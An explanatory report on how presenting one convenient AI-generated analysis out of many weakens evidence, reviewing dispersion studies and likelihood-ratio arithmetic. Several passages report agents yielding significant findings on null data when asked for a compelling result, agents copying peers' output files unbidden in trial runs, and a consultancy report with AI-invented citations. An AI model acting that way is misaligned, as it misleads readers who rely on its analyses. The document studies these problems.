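# Choosing the most convenient of many AI-generated analyses

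## What it means to choose one report among many

Selection among reports means choosing which of several finished analyses of the same question to show. Researchers and consultants have long been tempted to do this, but the price of a second analysis used to limit it. AI systems have removed most of that price. A company, an agency or a single researcher can now order forty complete analyses of a dataset in an afternoon, read the conclusions, and pass on the one that suits them. Even if every figure in that report is correct, its reader may come away more confident than the data justify, because nothing in the report shows that it was chosen from many.

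### AI analysts and their runs

An AI analyst is an AI system that takes data and a question and produces a finished analysis with a written conclusion. Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, built a typical one. They gave a language model a dataset, a hypothesis in plain English and the quantity to estimate, along with a Python session, a command line and a file editor. The model wrote code, ran it, revised it based on the output, and ended with a report stating whether the data supported the hypothesis. A run is one complete execution, from data and instructions to finished report. No human intervened during a run, and each run was limited to 250 messages or one hour.

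Two runs with the same data and instructions can produce different conclusions because a language model's text is generated partly at random. The model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every token that could come next (Huyen, 2024). The software then draws one at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the text, and the model uses the longer text to compute the next set of probabilities.

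Temperature controls how randomly the software chooses each token. At temperature T, the software in effect raises each token's probability to the power 1/T, then rescales the results to sum to one. Suppose an AI analyst is about to define a wrongful refusal of a benefit claim. The model gives probability 0.6 to the word "appeal" (count the refusals that a tribunal overturned) and 0.4 to the word "review" (count those that caseworkers reversed themselves). At a temperature of 1, 40% of runs adopt the second definition. That share falls to about 31% at 0.5 and rises to about 45% at 2. At zero, the software always chooses the most probable token, so every run adopts the first definition.

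A single word of this kind can matter a good deal because all the later text builds on it. A different word can lead the code to select different rows, which changes the regression's inputs and may change the conclusion. Cui and Alexander (2026), in *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes*, had six models repeat a five-step analysis of public appointments in the Canadian province of New Brunswick. The runs differed mostly in how they prepared the data, for example in how they sorted records, how they handled missing values and which records they included. A fork is a point in an analysis with two or more defensible options, and a specification is one complete path through the forks, giving one estimate. Ten forks with two options each allow 1,024 specifications.

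Fixing the random seed often does not make a commercial service produce the same report twice. The seed is the starting number that a random number generator turns into the long sequence used for the random draws, and the same seed gives the same sequence. The software developer Willison (2025) says that why the output still varies is a very common question. The usual answer, which Willison had also accepted, is that computers round their sums, so the order of additions affects the last digits, and processors working in parallel do not always finish in the same order. Setting the temperature to zero does not guarantee identical reports either. *LLMbench* (2026), which presents a tool for comparing model outputs, describes that setting as deterministic. In theory it is, but engineers report in Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) that hosted models still vary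 at zero, and Cui and Alexander got differing estimates from identical prompts at that setting. Some providers have also withdrawn the temperature control. According to OpenRouter (2026), a service that sells access to many models, Claude Opus 4.7 ignores any temperature the user sets.

Because runs vary, it can be useful to make n of them and keep the one that scores highest on some criterion, a technique known as best of n. Huyen lists sampling several outputs among the ways to improve a model's performance. The technique causes little trouble in programming, because a function either passes its tests or fails them, and one success is enough no matter how many attempts it took. There is no such test for evaluating a policy. Fa and Culjak (2026), in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, argue that repeated attempts at a program get closer to working code, whereas repeated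 analyses of a fixed dataset mostly produce more plausible stories, which only new measurements can narrow down.

### A ministry, a vendor and forty runs

Suppose a ministry uses an AI system to handle benefit claims and must decide whether the system has reduced wrongful refusals. The vendor submits an AI-written evaluation concluding that it has. The evaluation comes with its data, code and definitions, and the ministry's statisticians get the same figures when they run the code. They do not know that the vendor ran the analysis forty times, read all forty conclusions and sent the one it liked best. In some of the reports wrongful refusals fell, in others there was no clear change, and in a few they rose. The runs differed in choices such as whether to count appeals or internal reviews, whether to compare with the previous year or with offices that did not yet have the system, and whether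 to leave out the weeks of the changeover.

The example is invented, but governments already act on analyses that AI has helped to produce. In December 2024 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations engaged the consulting firm Deloitte to review the computer system behind its automated welfare penalties. In a letter that the Department of Finance (2025) later released, Deloitte said that it had used tools built on ChatGPT, with its client's consent, to support its analysis of the system's code, and that staff had then used generative AI to shorten a summary of a court case and complete the citations.

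Deloitte's report for the Australian government cost A$440,000. Castanet's *Deloitte to partially refund Australian government for report with apparent AI-generated errors* (2025) reports that it contained an invented quotation from a federal court judgment and references to works that do not exist. Chris Rudge, a researcher in health and welfare law at Sydney University, noticed the problem because the report credited a professor there with a book he had never heard of. In a letter, Deloitte maintained that staff had reviewed the AI output before using it and had caught some of the errors. But six weeks later, the firm's chief executive apologised in a second letter (Deloitte, 2025), which accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations kept the recommendations. In the note accompanying its *Targeted Compliance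 Framework Assurance Review* (2025), officials wrote that they had begun work on the urgent actions. In February 2026 they again replaced the text with a corrected version.

There is no sign that Deloitte made many runs and picked one, and the firm says AI had a supporting part in the work. The report failed on details that an outsider could look up, such as whether a book exists. If the firm had instead picked the most convenient of forty sound analyses, Rudge could not have discovered that by looking up such details.

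### The definition

The presenter commissions the runs and shows a report to the reader, who must use it to make a decision. Selection among reports happens when a presenter has two or more finished reports from separate runs on the same data and question, and which one they show depends on the reports' conclusions.

To test whether the vendor's choice depends on the conclusion, suppose two of its reports swapped conclusions but remained equally well made. If the vendor would now send the other one, its choice depends on the conclusion. A vendor that labels its submission "the most favourable of forty" has still selected, but the ministry can allow for that. Selection does harm when the reader thinks the chosen report is the only one.

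Choosing one report among many is easy to confuse with several similar practices, such as leaving results out of a report. Suppose a single run tested six measures of wrongful refusal and its report mentions only the two that improved. A ministry that obtains that run's code and logs can find the other four. When someone instead chooses one report from forty runs, the submitted run's files are complete and match its report line by line, and the unwelcome results are in the other thirty-nine runs' folders.

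Another is p-hacking, which Kosch and Feger (2025), in *Prompt-Hacking*, describe as tuning the data or the statistical analysis to reach a significant p-value. (The p-value is the probability of a result at least as strong as the observed one if there were no real effect.) A human p-hacker adjusts an analysis while watching its result, for example by dropping a variable or adding participants. The vendor in the example only chooses among forty finished runs, each of which may have gone straight from plan to conclusion without an improper step. The effect on the reader is much the same, since in both cases someone has picked a result for being favourable.

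In 2013, the statistician Andrew Gelman and his co-author Eric Loken gave the name "garden of forking paths" to a subtler problem, which can arise even when an analyst acts in good faith and runs only one analysis. For example, an analyst might see in the data that successful appeals have dropped and reasonably choose appeals as the measure. Different data would have led the same analyst to another reasonable measure, so the result is one of many the analyst could have produced. Those other analyses are hypothetical, whereas the vendor's thirty-nine alternatives exist and the vendor has read them. But both cases involve the same choices about how to analyze the data, and those choices give the vendor different reports to pick from.

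Finally, best of n can be used to find the best-made analysis. The vendor might ask someone who cannot see the results to score the forty reports on whether the code does what the text describes and whether the sample matches the instructions, and then submit the report with the highest score. This is quality control, and it passes the test above. In practice, though, a measure of quality may depend partly on the result. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) examined two open-source systems that carry out and write up machine-learning research. Each system chose which experiments to report by an internal score. In both, the scoring had access to results on the test set, the data that researchers hold back for the final evaluation. It favoured experiments that did well on the test set, even when their training or validation results were weak.

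### Four borderline cases

A user may reword the prompt until the answer "looks right". Kosch and Feger's early name for this is prompt-hacking. They use PARKing, for "Prompt Adjustments to Reach Known Outcomes", for the systematic version, in which a researcher changes the prompt until the output fits a hypothesis already held. This fits the definition because each wording yields a finished report and the user stops at the first welcome conclusion, even though the reports arrive one after another. Rewording is, if anything, worse than repeating the same prompt, since a leading prompt can also shift what the runs tend to conclude. Some rewording is innocent. A user who rewords because the first run misread a date column is making a correction, provided they would have fixed the same mistake if they had liked the conclusion. A user who asks about new applicants after asking about all applicants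 has changed the question, so the two reports are no longer alternatives to choose between.

In an opinion paper, Kosch and Feger advise against most data analysis with language models ("just don't do it"), largely because they consider the models biased and unstable. The concern about choosing a convenient report doesn't require advice that broad. Selection would be a problem even with an unbiased AI analyst, as long as its runs differed.

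A product may silently sample several answers and show only the one scored highest by a preference model, which is trained to predict which answers people would rather have. Whether this is selection among reports depends on what raises the score. It is quality control if only clarity and correct code do, but selection if a confident or agreeable conclusion also helps. In that case, the product's operator has become a presenter without meaning to mislead anyone. A vendor using such a product could request and receive one report, then tell the ministry in good faith that there had been a single run when the product had made eight.

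When an agent fits a hundred statistical models in one run and reports only one, it omits the other ninety-nine from a single report. Luo and colleagues call the general pattern post-hoc selection bias and liken it to p-hacking. Omitting fits may harm the reader's confidence as much as choosing one report among many. The two differ in practice because the omitted fits are in the log of the run that produced the report, so a reader who gets the complete log can find them.

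If twenty organisations each make one run and only those pleased with the result publish, the definition does not apply, because no presenter had two reports to choose between. The public record still ends up looking as if one party had selected from twenty. Researchers call this publication bias. *Dead Science Walking* (2026), a position paper on AI systems that generate research, warns that if null results are missing from the record, faster production amplifies the omission, and the skewed record then feeds later systems. Unlike the vendor, every organisation here can truthfully declare that it made one run. A rule requiring presenters to disclose all their runs would not affect the organisations that present nothing.

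### The argument

The worry about the ministry's report can be set out in four premises.

1. Runs on the same data and question reach different conclusions.
2. Further runs cost the presenter next to nothing.
3. Each report, taken alone, passes inspection.
4. The reader does not know how many runs there were.

The report shown is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. A favourable evaluation is evidence that the system works to the extent that it would be more likely if the system worked than if it didn't. A single run is usually at least somewhat more likely to be favourable if the system works. With forty runs to choose from, the vendor could probably have found a favourable report either way, yet the ministry is giving the chosen report the weight of a single run. How much less weight it deserves can be calculated. The report may well be right that wrongful refusals have fallen.

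How much AI runs disagree is an empirical question, and the answer varies with the topic being analyzed. Bertran and colleagues found runs that passed an audit but still disagreed on the direction of an effect. If forty runs all agree, the reader loses nothing when only one of them is reported.

A vendor can now produce many analyses more cheaply than a firm could ten years ago. Studies in which many human teams analyse one dataset take months or years and require coordinating dozens of groups, whereas Bertran and colleagues made 4,946 runs for a single paper. Fa and Culjak describe the marginal cost as approaching zero. Unwanted results are also easier to hide. If a firm commissioned forty consultancies and buried thirty-nine of the evaluations, the people on those thirty-nine teams would know, whereas a vendor that runs forty AI analyses can delete the files.

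A small demonstration by Fa and Culjak suggests that a convenient report can pass inspection, which is the premise that sounds least plausible. They had two agents analyse the same US health survey, telling one to find that people with more vitamin D in their blood have fewer depressive symptoms and the other to find no relation. Both had to keep to defensible epidemiological choices. The first agent reported a small but clearly significant association (p = 0.0006) and the second reported none (p = 0.855). On a common scale, the two estimates are closer than the reports' wording suggests. The first, a fall of 0.0045 points on the depression scale per unit of vitamin D, lies inside the second agent's confidence interval. But the conclusions are still opposed, and a reader who saw only one report would have no obvious reason to doubt it. This was one pair of runs with opposite instructions,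 and Fa and Culjak did not test the reports on reviewers. A presenter, however, can inspect the reports first and choose from those that pass. When Bertran and colleagues gave neutral instructions, their AI auditor rejected 23 per cent of runs. At that rate the vendor would still have about thirty-one of its forty to choose from.

The easiest premise to change is that the reader does not know how many runs were made. Some proposals would change it directly by requiring presenters to disclose every run or commit to one before seeing it. The ministry could also compare the report with fresh runs, which would not require taking the vendor's word. These measures would be useful even if a sensible ministry already distrusts a vendor's evaluation of its own product. A ministry that cannot see the number of runs has to apply the same distrust to a vendor that made one run and submitted it unread,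 and that vendor cannot get credit for its restraint.

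## How far repeated AI analyses of one question disagree

The ministry has a problem only if the vendor's forty runs reached different conclusions. Dispersion is how much the conclusions differ between runs on the same data and question, and it has three sources. Runs differ by chance even under identical instructions. Different models tend to analyze data differently, so changing the model changes the mix of conclusions. And whoever writes the instructions can push every run in one direction. A vendor can exploit all three. The ministry could ask to see the record of a leading instruction, but it would find nothing suspicious in the files of a run that reached the convenient conclusion by chance under a neutral prompt.

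### The human baseline

Human analysts disagree too, and a few large experiments provide a comparison for the AI results. Bertran and colleagues describe one published in 2018, in which 29 teams examined whether football referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players. Twenty teams found statistically significant evidence that they do, and nine did not. In another, 73 teams used the same international survey to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), who later gave the task to AI, report in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* that the teams' estimates ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. The teams' conclusions varied much less, with only 8 of 72 supporting the hypothesis.

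The organisers of such experiments may have picked datasets on which they expected analysts to disagree. To avoid this bias, Aczel, Szaszi, Clelland and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences*, drew a stratified random sample of 100 published studies and took one claim from each. At least five independent analysts reanalysed the original data from each study, and in total 457 analysts produced 504 reanalyses. In about 74% of these, the analysts reached the original conclusion. In 24% they found no effect or were inconclusive, and in 2% they found the opposite effect. The size of the effect varied more than the conclusion did. Only 34% of the new estimates were within 0.05 standard deviations of the original, and 57% were within 0.20.

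Analysts' self-rated statistical expertise made no visible difference, but the type of study did. Reanalysts unanimously backed the original claim in nearly half of the experiments but in fewer than a third of the observational studies. *Same Data, Different Results* (2026), a press summary from the Max Planck Institute for the Study of Crime, Security and Law, describes the new conclusions as "completely different" from the original ones, which is wrong for about three-quarters of them. The level of agreement may be slightly inflated, because the analysts had the published paper and some may have followed its choices.

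These figures suggest that a presenter with a handful of ordinary human analyses could, on many questions, replace a clear finding with an inconclusive one, or the reverse, but could seldom find a competent analysis that reached the opposite conclusion.

### Chance alone

Cui and Alexander designed their experiment to isolate the variation due to chance. They combined six models, four temperatures and two ways of prompting (all the instructions at once, or one step at a time), and ran each combination ten times, for 480 runs in total. In each run, the model had to merge several files of government appointments, work out which were reappointments, calculate yearly rates for each department and fit a regression. The regression slopes varied in sign and size, even at temperature zero.

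Most of this disagreement is not serious. The t-statistic is the estimate divided by its standard error, and by convention it has to pass about 2 in either direction before an analyst calls a result significant. In most runs it was near zero, as it was in the analysis that a human did for comparison. If one run finds a slightly rising trend and another a slightly falling one, but neither trend is distinguishable from zero, both runs support the same conclusion. The t-statistic did not pass 2 in any of the step-by-step runs. It did in a small number of the all-at-once runs, and a presenter who wanted a trend would have needed only one of those.

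The estimates also fell into clusters, as one would expect if a few discrete choices produced them. One such choice is how to order records with the same date. To decide whether an appointment is a reappointment, the code sorts a person's records by date and treats the earliest as the first appointment. When two records tie, the sorting method determines which comes first, and that can change a department's rate and then the slope. A report is unlikely to include this detail, and few readers would think to ask about it.

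The experiment shows that chance can change an estimate and occasionally a conclusion. It is weaker evidence about how often a competent AI analyst would change its conclusion, because it covers one task on one dataset and the models wrote their code in a single pass, without running and revising it as an AI analyst does. Some of the differences were probably plain errors. For instance, some models left out files, which a careful reviewer might catch. When a model's reappointment rates differed from the human analyst's, they were nearly always too low, which looks more like a shared mistake than a range of defensible opinions.

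Letting a model run and revise its code removes many errors. In *AI Agents and Prompt Engineering in Econometric Coding*, Galiani, López and Sosa (2026) gave two models 40 coding tasks in three statistical languages, and the success rate rose from 79% to 97% when the models could execute their own scripts. This eliminated almost all the failures in which a script crashed or returned incomplete results, but only about half of those in which it ran smoothly and returned a wrong value. Some of the disagreement among AI analyses will therefore come from errors that nothing in the output reveals, and a presenter can select an erroneous analysis as easily as a defensible one.

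Newer models' results still vary by chance. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a benchmark of software engineering tasks that includes repeated runs of current models on the same task, reports that the standard deviation of the score within a task was 7.3 points for GPT-6 Astra, 13.6 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 16.9 for Claude Fable 5.1. Fable's average over the whole benchmark moved by only about 0.4 points from one round of runs to the next, because chance differences on individual tasks cancelled out. A vendor submits one analysis of one question, so its result doesn't benefit from this averaging. These are programming scores, so they don't directly measure how much conclusions from data would vary.

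### One hundred and fifty agents on one dataset

A larger experiment comes closer to the vendor's situation, because its agents could explore the data, run code and write a full report. Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, gave 150 Claude Code agents ten years of trades and price quotes for SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500 share index. Each agent estimated the yearly change in six features of the market. The agents worked alone, then revised their reports after reading AI-written reviews, then revised again after reading the five top-rated reports. The three stages together cost $1,558, about $3.50 per agent per stage, and took about 25 hours. Gao and Xiao modelled their experiment on a human one that used 343 researchers and about 27 person-years of work.

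The table gives the results of the first stage. The interquartile range is the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles, so it covers the middle half of the agents. The last column gives the fork that explained the most variance and the share it explained.

| Feature of the market | Median estimate (% per year) | Interquartile range (points) | Most important fork |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | −0.06 | 2.43 | absolute or signed values (17%) |
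| Quoted spread | −6.21 | 0.43 | logarithm or level (88%) |
| Realised spread | 4.75 | 5.28 | how to weight trades (14%) |
| Trading volume | 5.84 | 10.69 | dollars or shares (95%) |
| Volatility | 3.08 | 0.54 | logarithm or level (21%) |
| Price impact | −10.31 | 10.34 | type of measure (62%) |

The agents disagreed about trading volume because some measured it in shares and others in dollars. Those that counted shares found that volume fell by a median of 4.6% a year, while those that counted dollars found that it rose by 6.1%. Dollar volume is the number of shares traded times their price, and it rose even though fewer shares changed hands because SPY's price nearly tripled over the period.

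Those two figures are 10.7 points apart, which is also the interquartile range for all 150 agents. They match because 60 agents counted shares, which puts the 25th percentile among them and the 75th among the agents that counted dollars. Within each group, the middle half of the estimates spanned at most 0.25 points. The choice between shares and dollars explains 95% of the variance, meaning that replacing every estimate with its group's average would preserve that much of it.

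Neither group made a mistake. "Volume" has two ordinary meanings, and the two quantities moved in opposite directions over this decade. Someone who wanted to present trading in the fund as growing, or as shrinking, could have found dozens of sound reports to cite, though a careful reader would see which unit each report used. A similar choice in the efficiency question is harder to notice. A common measure of efficiency is autocorrelation, or how well one return predicts the next, which should be near zero in an efficient market. An agent can track its signed value or its distance from zero. If autocorrelation goes from −0.10 to −0.05, the signed value rises while the distance from zero shrinks. Among agents that used this measure, the median trend was 1.6% a year under one computation and −0.6% under the other.

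The agents also largely agreed on some measures in the table. For the quoted spread, the gap between the best buying and selling prices, the middle half of the agents all found a fall of roughly 6% a year. One fork explains 88% of the variance in these estimates, but there was hardly any variance. The agents' estimates for volatility were nearly as close together.

Each report gave a standard error, which covers only the uncertainty from having one sample of data. On four of the six questions, the interquartile range across agents was more than three times a typical agent's standard error. The ratio would have been about 1.35 if the agents had differed only as much as one fixed analysis would differ between fresh samples. A reader who took one report's standard error as the full uncertainty would have been far too confident on those four questions.

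AI review barely brought the agents' estimates closer together. After reading the reviews, 42% of agents changed their measure, but the interquartile ranges stayed almost the same. Across all six questions, slightly more estimates moved away from the median (36%) than towards it (28%).

Reading the top-rated reports had a much larger effect. Within the groups of agents that settled on the same measure, the interquartile range fell by 80% to 99%. Most of this looks like copying. On efficiency, 71% of the agents that had used autocorrelation switched to the measure in the top-rated reports. On volume, 87% of the agents that had counted dollars switched to shares, while 68% of those that had counted shares switched to dollars, so the disagreement remained. Gao and Xiao conclude that the agents agreed on whom to copy rather than on what was correct. Agreement among a vendor's agents is therefore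 not confirmation if they can read one another's work. Agents can also copy without being told to. In trial runs before Gao and Xiao isolated the agents, some found the others' output files and took their contents.

The agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6. An earlier version of the paper, *Nonstandard Errors in AI Agents* (2026), dates the experiment to March 2026 or before. Newer models may choose differently, but greater ability seems unlikely to settle whether volume means shares or dollars.

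### Differences between models

Part of the spread among the 150 agents came from mixing two models made by the same company. On the efficiency question, 87% of the Sonnet agents measured autocorrelation, and every Opus agent used the variance ratio. Gao and Xiao found significant differences of this kind on all six questions and describe the models as having stable "empirical styles".

They also ran 35 agents on OpenAI's Codex as a check. The two companies' agents agreed almost exactly where the question left little doubt about what to measure, with a median fall of 6.2% a year in the quoted spread for both. On volume, 34 of the 35 Codex agents counted shares, and the interquartile range was 1.7 points, compared with 10.7 for the Claude agents. The one that counted dollars found a rise of 5.8%, close to what the Claude agents that counted dollars found. Someone using only Codex could have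 concluded that the question had one answer. Close agreement between runs of one model may reflect a tendency of that model, in which case changing the model is an easy way to reach a different conclusion.

Huang, Menkveld and Yu (2026) found a similar pattern in finance. In *AI “Errors”*, they took a task that 164 human teams had completed using data on 720 million trades in European index futures, and had GPT-5.2 complete it 158 times. They report that the AI estimates were generally less dispersed than the human ones, but the difference varied by hypothesis and measure. The interquartile range, which covers the middle half of the estimates, was narrower for the AI runs on three of the six hypotheses, equal on one and wider on two. The distance between the 10th and 90th percentiles, which takes in more of the extreme results, was narrower for the AI runs on five. The largest gap was on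 clients' trading revenue, where the interquartile range was 4.5 points for the AI estimates and 21.4 for the human ones.

The AI runs agreed more closely than the human teams mainly because they chose from a narrower range of methods. On the two hypotheses for which Huang and colleagues detail these choices, all 158 runs fitted a straight-line trend, whereas about six in ten human teams averaged relative changes from one period to the next. A sizeable minority of the human teams trimmed extreme values or dropped the opening and closing minutes of trading, but no AI run did either. All 150 of Gao and Xiao's agents also fitted a trend regression, though Gao and Xiao note that the wording of their instructions may have encouraged this.

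The narrower spread of the AI estimates is partly an improvement. Many of the most extreme human results came from averaging daily relative changes and compounding them over a year, which biases the annual figure, and the AI runs avoided such results. But on the more complicated hypotheses, the AI estimates also centered on different values from the human ones, and nobody knows which are closer to the truth.

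Two features of the experiment limit what it can show about a vendor. First, the exchange's data were confidential, so GPT-5.2 saw only a description of them and wrote code that the researchers ran locally. The model could repair code that failed, but it could not look at the trades and adjust its approach, which probably reduced the spread of its estimates. Second, the AI estimates varied much more than the human ones on one of the simplest hypotheses, about the share of client trades placed as market orders (a spread of 4.1 points against 0.8). That spread disappeared when Huang and colleagues mapped each run onto a standard list of forks, so something outside the list must have caused it, possibly coding errors.

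### The case for agreement

The best evidence that AI analysts can agree comes from a study of the immigration question. Alizadeh and colleagues ran two coding agents, Claude Code (using Opus 4.7) and Codex (using GPT-5.5), twenty times each on the survey data that the 73 human teams had used. Both agents had web access and could install software, and nobody intervened during a run.

The AI analyses varied a great deal in method. Claude Code fitted an average of 53 statistical models per run and Codex 18, while the human teams in a random sample of twenty averaged 16. No model from either agent matched any of the sampled human models on all 174 recorded decisions. The results were nevertheless similar. The confidence interval included zero in 77% of Claude Code's models, 61% of Codex's and 59% of the human teams'. On attitudes to jobs, unemployment and income differences, neither agent's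 estimates differed detectably from the human teams' in a statistical test. Both agents' estimates did differ from the human teams' on a composite scale built from several survey items.

The runs agreed even more closely on the verdict. Eighteen of the twenty Claude Code runs and seventeen of the twenty Codex runs found no support for the hypothesis, about the same proportion as among the human teams. This is real agreement, reached by many different routes, and a reader shown one of these runs at random would probably not be misled. But a presenter chooses which run to show, and two Claude Code runs and three Codex runs did find support. The vendor made forty analyses, twice as many as in either set of runs.

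### What instructions add

Alizadeh and colleagues then changed the instructions. In one version, the prompt told the agent that it was a social scientist who believes that immigration strongly reduces support for social policies. This changed the agents' choice of methods but not their average estimates. The number of supportive verdicts rose from two to five for Claude Code and from three to four for Codex, changes too small to distinguish from chance with twenty runs.

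In the other version, called confirmatory, the agent was instructed to explore defensible alternatives and select the results closest to the hypothesis. Claude Code's supportive verdicts rose from two in twenty to eighteen, and Codex's from three to five. The coefficients changed far less than the verdicts. The share of Claude Code's estimates that were significant in the hypothesised direction rose from about 19% to 26%, which is within the margin of error.

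The verdict could change while the estimates stayed the same because a run usually produced many estimates and had to draw a single conclusion from them. Under neutral instructions, half of Claude Code's conclusions cited a rule that the run had set in advance, for example that at least four of six coefficients must be negative and significant. Under the confirmatory prompt, only two of twenty did. One run instead relied on the fact that 16 of 18 effects pointed in the expected direction, a criterion that doesn't require any of them to be significant. A reader who compares such a verdict with the table of coefficients has a fair chance of noticing the mismatch.

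Alizadeh and colleagues infer that the bias lies in interpretation and not in estimation. This may be too simple, because they averaged over all the models in a run, which hides which model the agent presented as its main result. An agent could search for one favourable estimate and base its conclusion on it while barely changing the average.

Other experiments suggest that estimates do move when agents can try different analyses. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) found that agents with opposed beliefs began with nearly identical estimates on the same immigration question, then diverged over ten rounds of fitting models. Bertran and colleagues found that describing a hypothesis as plausible produced only modest shifts, while asking for confirmation produced much larger ones.

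In the most recent study, *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) simulated datasets in which every true effect was zero and asked four current agents for one compelling, defensible finding. An analysis fixed in advance would be significant 5% of the time. Claude Opus 5.5 reported a significant result 54% of the time and GPT-6.1 Sol 88%, and the highest figure among the four was 98%. The agents could choose the hypothesis as well as the method, so they had more freedom than the vendor, for whom the ministry had set the question. However, many people would ask for a compelling finding without thinking that the request could bias the result.

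On real data the models behaved less uniformly. Gunsilius and colleagues gave AI agents the dataset from a well-known 1994 study of minimum wages and employment, asked for the most statistically compelling result, and reran the agents on subsamples. GPT-6.1 Sol was nearly twice as likely to report its chosen analysis on subsamples where that analysis looked favourable. Claude Sonnet 5.5 kept to the same specification whatever the data showed. This is desirable in an AI analyst, but the study is so famous that the model may have learned the standard analysis in training. On the immigration data, a third model, GPT-6 Luna, explicitly tried to limit its search and still reported its analysis 2.4 times as often when the result was significant.

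### Which questions leave room to choose

AI analyses disagree most when the question contains a term that can be measured in several ways and the measures move differently, as with trading volume and price impact. There is less room for choice with the quoted spread, which the quotes themselves contain, or with clients' share of trading in the futures data, which a field in the dataset identifies directly. On the hypothesis about clients' share, the middle half of the AI estimates spanned a tenth of a point. Analyses can still disagree about a simple measure, as the odd result on market orders shows, but that disagreement probably came from something a reviewer could correct.

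Analyses also disagree more when the true effect is near zero, because small choices can then change the sign of the estimate and sometimes its significance. This was the case for the appointments data and the immigration survey, where most analyses found "no clear effect" and a minority differed. When the effect is large, most choices don't change the conclusion. For example, the quoted spread fell by about 6% a year, and switching from levels to logarithms changed that estimate by a fraction of a percentage point.

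Experiments leave less room for analyses to disagree than observational data do, as Aczel and colleagues found with human analysts. Random assignment determines which groups to compare, whereas an analyst working with observational data has to choose a comparison group, a period and a set of controls.

Detailed instructions narrow the spread further. When Bertran and colleagues gave AI analysts the documented specification of one human team from the red-card study, the new estimates clustered around that team's result, even though the analysts could depart from it where they saw reason to. Naming only the quantity to estimate is not enough to produce this agreement, because the audited runs that disagreed on the direction of an effect had also been told which quantity to estimate.

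The ministry's question has most of the features that make repeated analyses disagree more. Analysts can choose how to measure a wrongful refusal and which comparison to make, the ministry did not assign the system to offices at random, and the system's effect may well be small. If the ministry had assigned it at random and counted only refusals that a tribunal overturned within six months, the vendor could still have made forty runs, but it would have had much less to choose from.

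## How choosing the best of n weakens the evidence

The more runs a vendor makes, the more likely it is to have a favourable one, and the less the ministry learns from receiving it. Elementary probability is enough to calculate both effects. The simplest model assumes the runs are independent, meaning that one run's conclusion does not change the chances for the next. Real runs share a dataset and often share analytical choices, which changes some of the numbers substantially.

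### How soon a favourable run turns up

Let q be the probability that a single run is favourable. The probability that none of n independent runs is favourable is (1 − q)^n, so the probability that at least one is favourable is 1 − (1 − q)^n.

Suppose a system has no effect, but 5% of runs find a clear improvement. A vendor who does one run has a 5% chance of finding an improvement to report. The chance of getting at least one such run passes one half at fourteen runs (51%) and reaches 64% at twenty and 87% at forty. Gao and Xiao paid roughly $3.50 per analysis, and at that price fourteen runs cost about $49.

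*Phantom Evidence* (Kamitani and Shirakawa, 2026) gives a rule for AI-assisted research in general. If each run has probability q of giving a favourable result, it takes roughly 0.69 divided by q runs to have an even chance of getting at least one. One run in ten was favourable when Alizadeh and colleagues gave Claude Code agents the immigration question, and at that rate seven runs are enough.

Much smaller searches also weaken the evidence. *Vibe Econometrics and the Analysis Contract* (2026) describes a product team that uses an AI assistant to estimate how an experiment affected the cost of winning a customer. The team tries four specifications and reports the most favourable, with a p-value not adjusted for the other three. If each had a 5% chance of a falsely favourable result and the four were independent, the chance of at least one such result would be 18.5%. The specifications use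 the same data, so they are not independent and the true figure is probably lower, but it is still above the 5% that a reader would assume.

### What a favourable report is worth

The likelihood ratio measures how strongly an observation supports one hypothesis over another. It is the probability of the observation if the first hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the second is true. After the observation, a reader's odds should be their earlier odds multiplied by this ratio, so a ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

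Suppose a run has a 0.7 probability of being favourable if the benefits system works and 0.2 if it does not. If the vendor fixed a single run in advance and it was favourable, the likelihood ratio is 0.7/0.2 = 3.5, and a ministry that began at even odds should now put the probability that the system works at 78%. If the vendor keeps the best of five, the ministry learns only that at least one of the five runs was favourable. The probability of that is 1 − 0.3^5 = 0.998 if the system works and 1 − 0.8^5 = 0.672 if it does not, so the likelihood ratio falls to 1.48.

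| Runs made | Chance of a favourable report if the system works | Chance if it does not | Likelihood ratio | Probability that it works, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 20% | 3.50 | 78% |
| 2 | 91% | 36% | 2.53 | 72% |
| 5 | 99.8% | 67% | 1.48 | 60% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 89% | 1.12 | 53% |
| 20 | over 99.9% | 98.8% | 1.01 | 50.3% |

The ratio falls as the number of runs grows because the first probability is already close to 1 and can barely rise, while the second keeps rising towards it. At twenty runs, the ministry learns almost nothing from a favourable report.

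A stricter standard for a "favourable" result delays this weakening but does not prevent it. In an illustration by Kamitani and Shirakawa, a convincing result appears 90% of the time when the claim is true and 2% of the time when it is false, a ratio of 45. If the researcher reports the best of twenty analyses, the 2% rises to 33% and the ratio falls to about 2.7.

If the ministry cannot tell how many runs the vendor made, it has to average over the possibilities. If it thinks a single run and the best of twenty are equally likely, the chance of a favourable report is 85% if the system works and 59% if it does not, a likelihood ratio of 1.43. A vendor that made one run and sent the report unread has supplied evidence with a ratio of 3.5, but the ministry gives it credit for less than half of that.

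Sometimes none of the five runs produces a favourable report. If the vendor then submitted its least bad one, the ministry could firmly conclude that the system does not work, because five failures are about 135 times as likely when it does not work as when it does. But the vendor might well send nothing. Whether the ministry should treat that silence as bad news depends on what it could expect a vendor with good news to reveal.

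### A reader who sees every run

The ministry loses none of this evidence if it receives all the reports. With five runs, each favourable report multiplies the odds by 3.5 and each unfavourable one by 0.3/0.8 = 0.375. Four favourable reports and one unfavourable give a ratio of 56. One favourable and four unfavourable give 0.07, or about 14 to 1 against the system. The ratio of 1.48 for an unexplained "best of five" is an average over all the cases in which the vendor had at least one favourable report to send. When the system does not work, only one of the five runs was favourable in 61% of those cases, and the ministry would have drawn the right conclusion if it had seen the other four.

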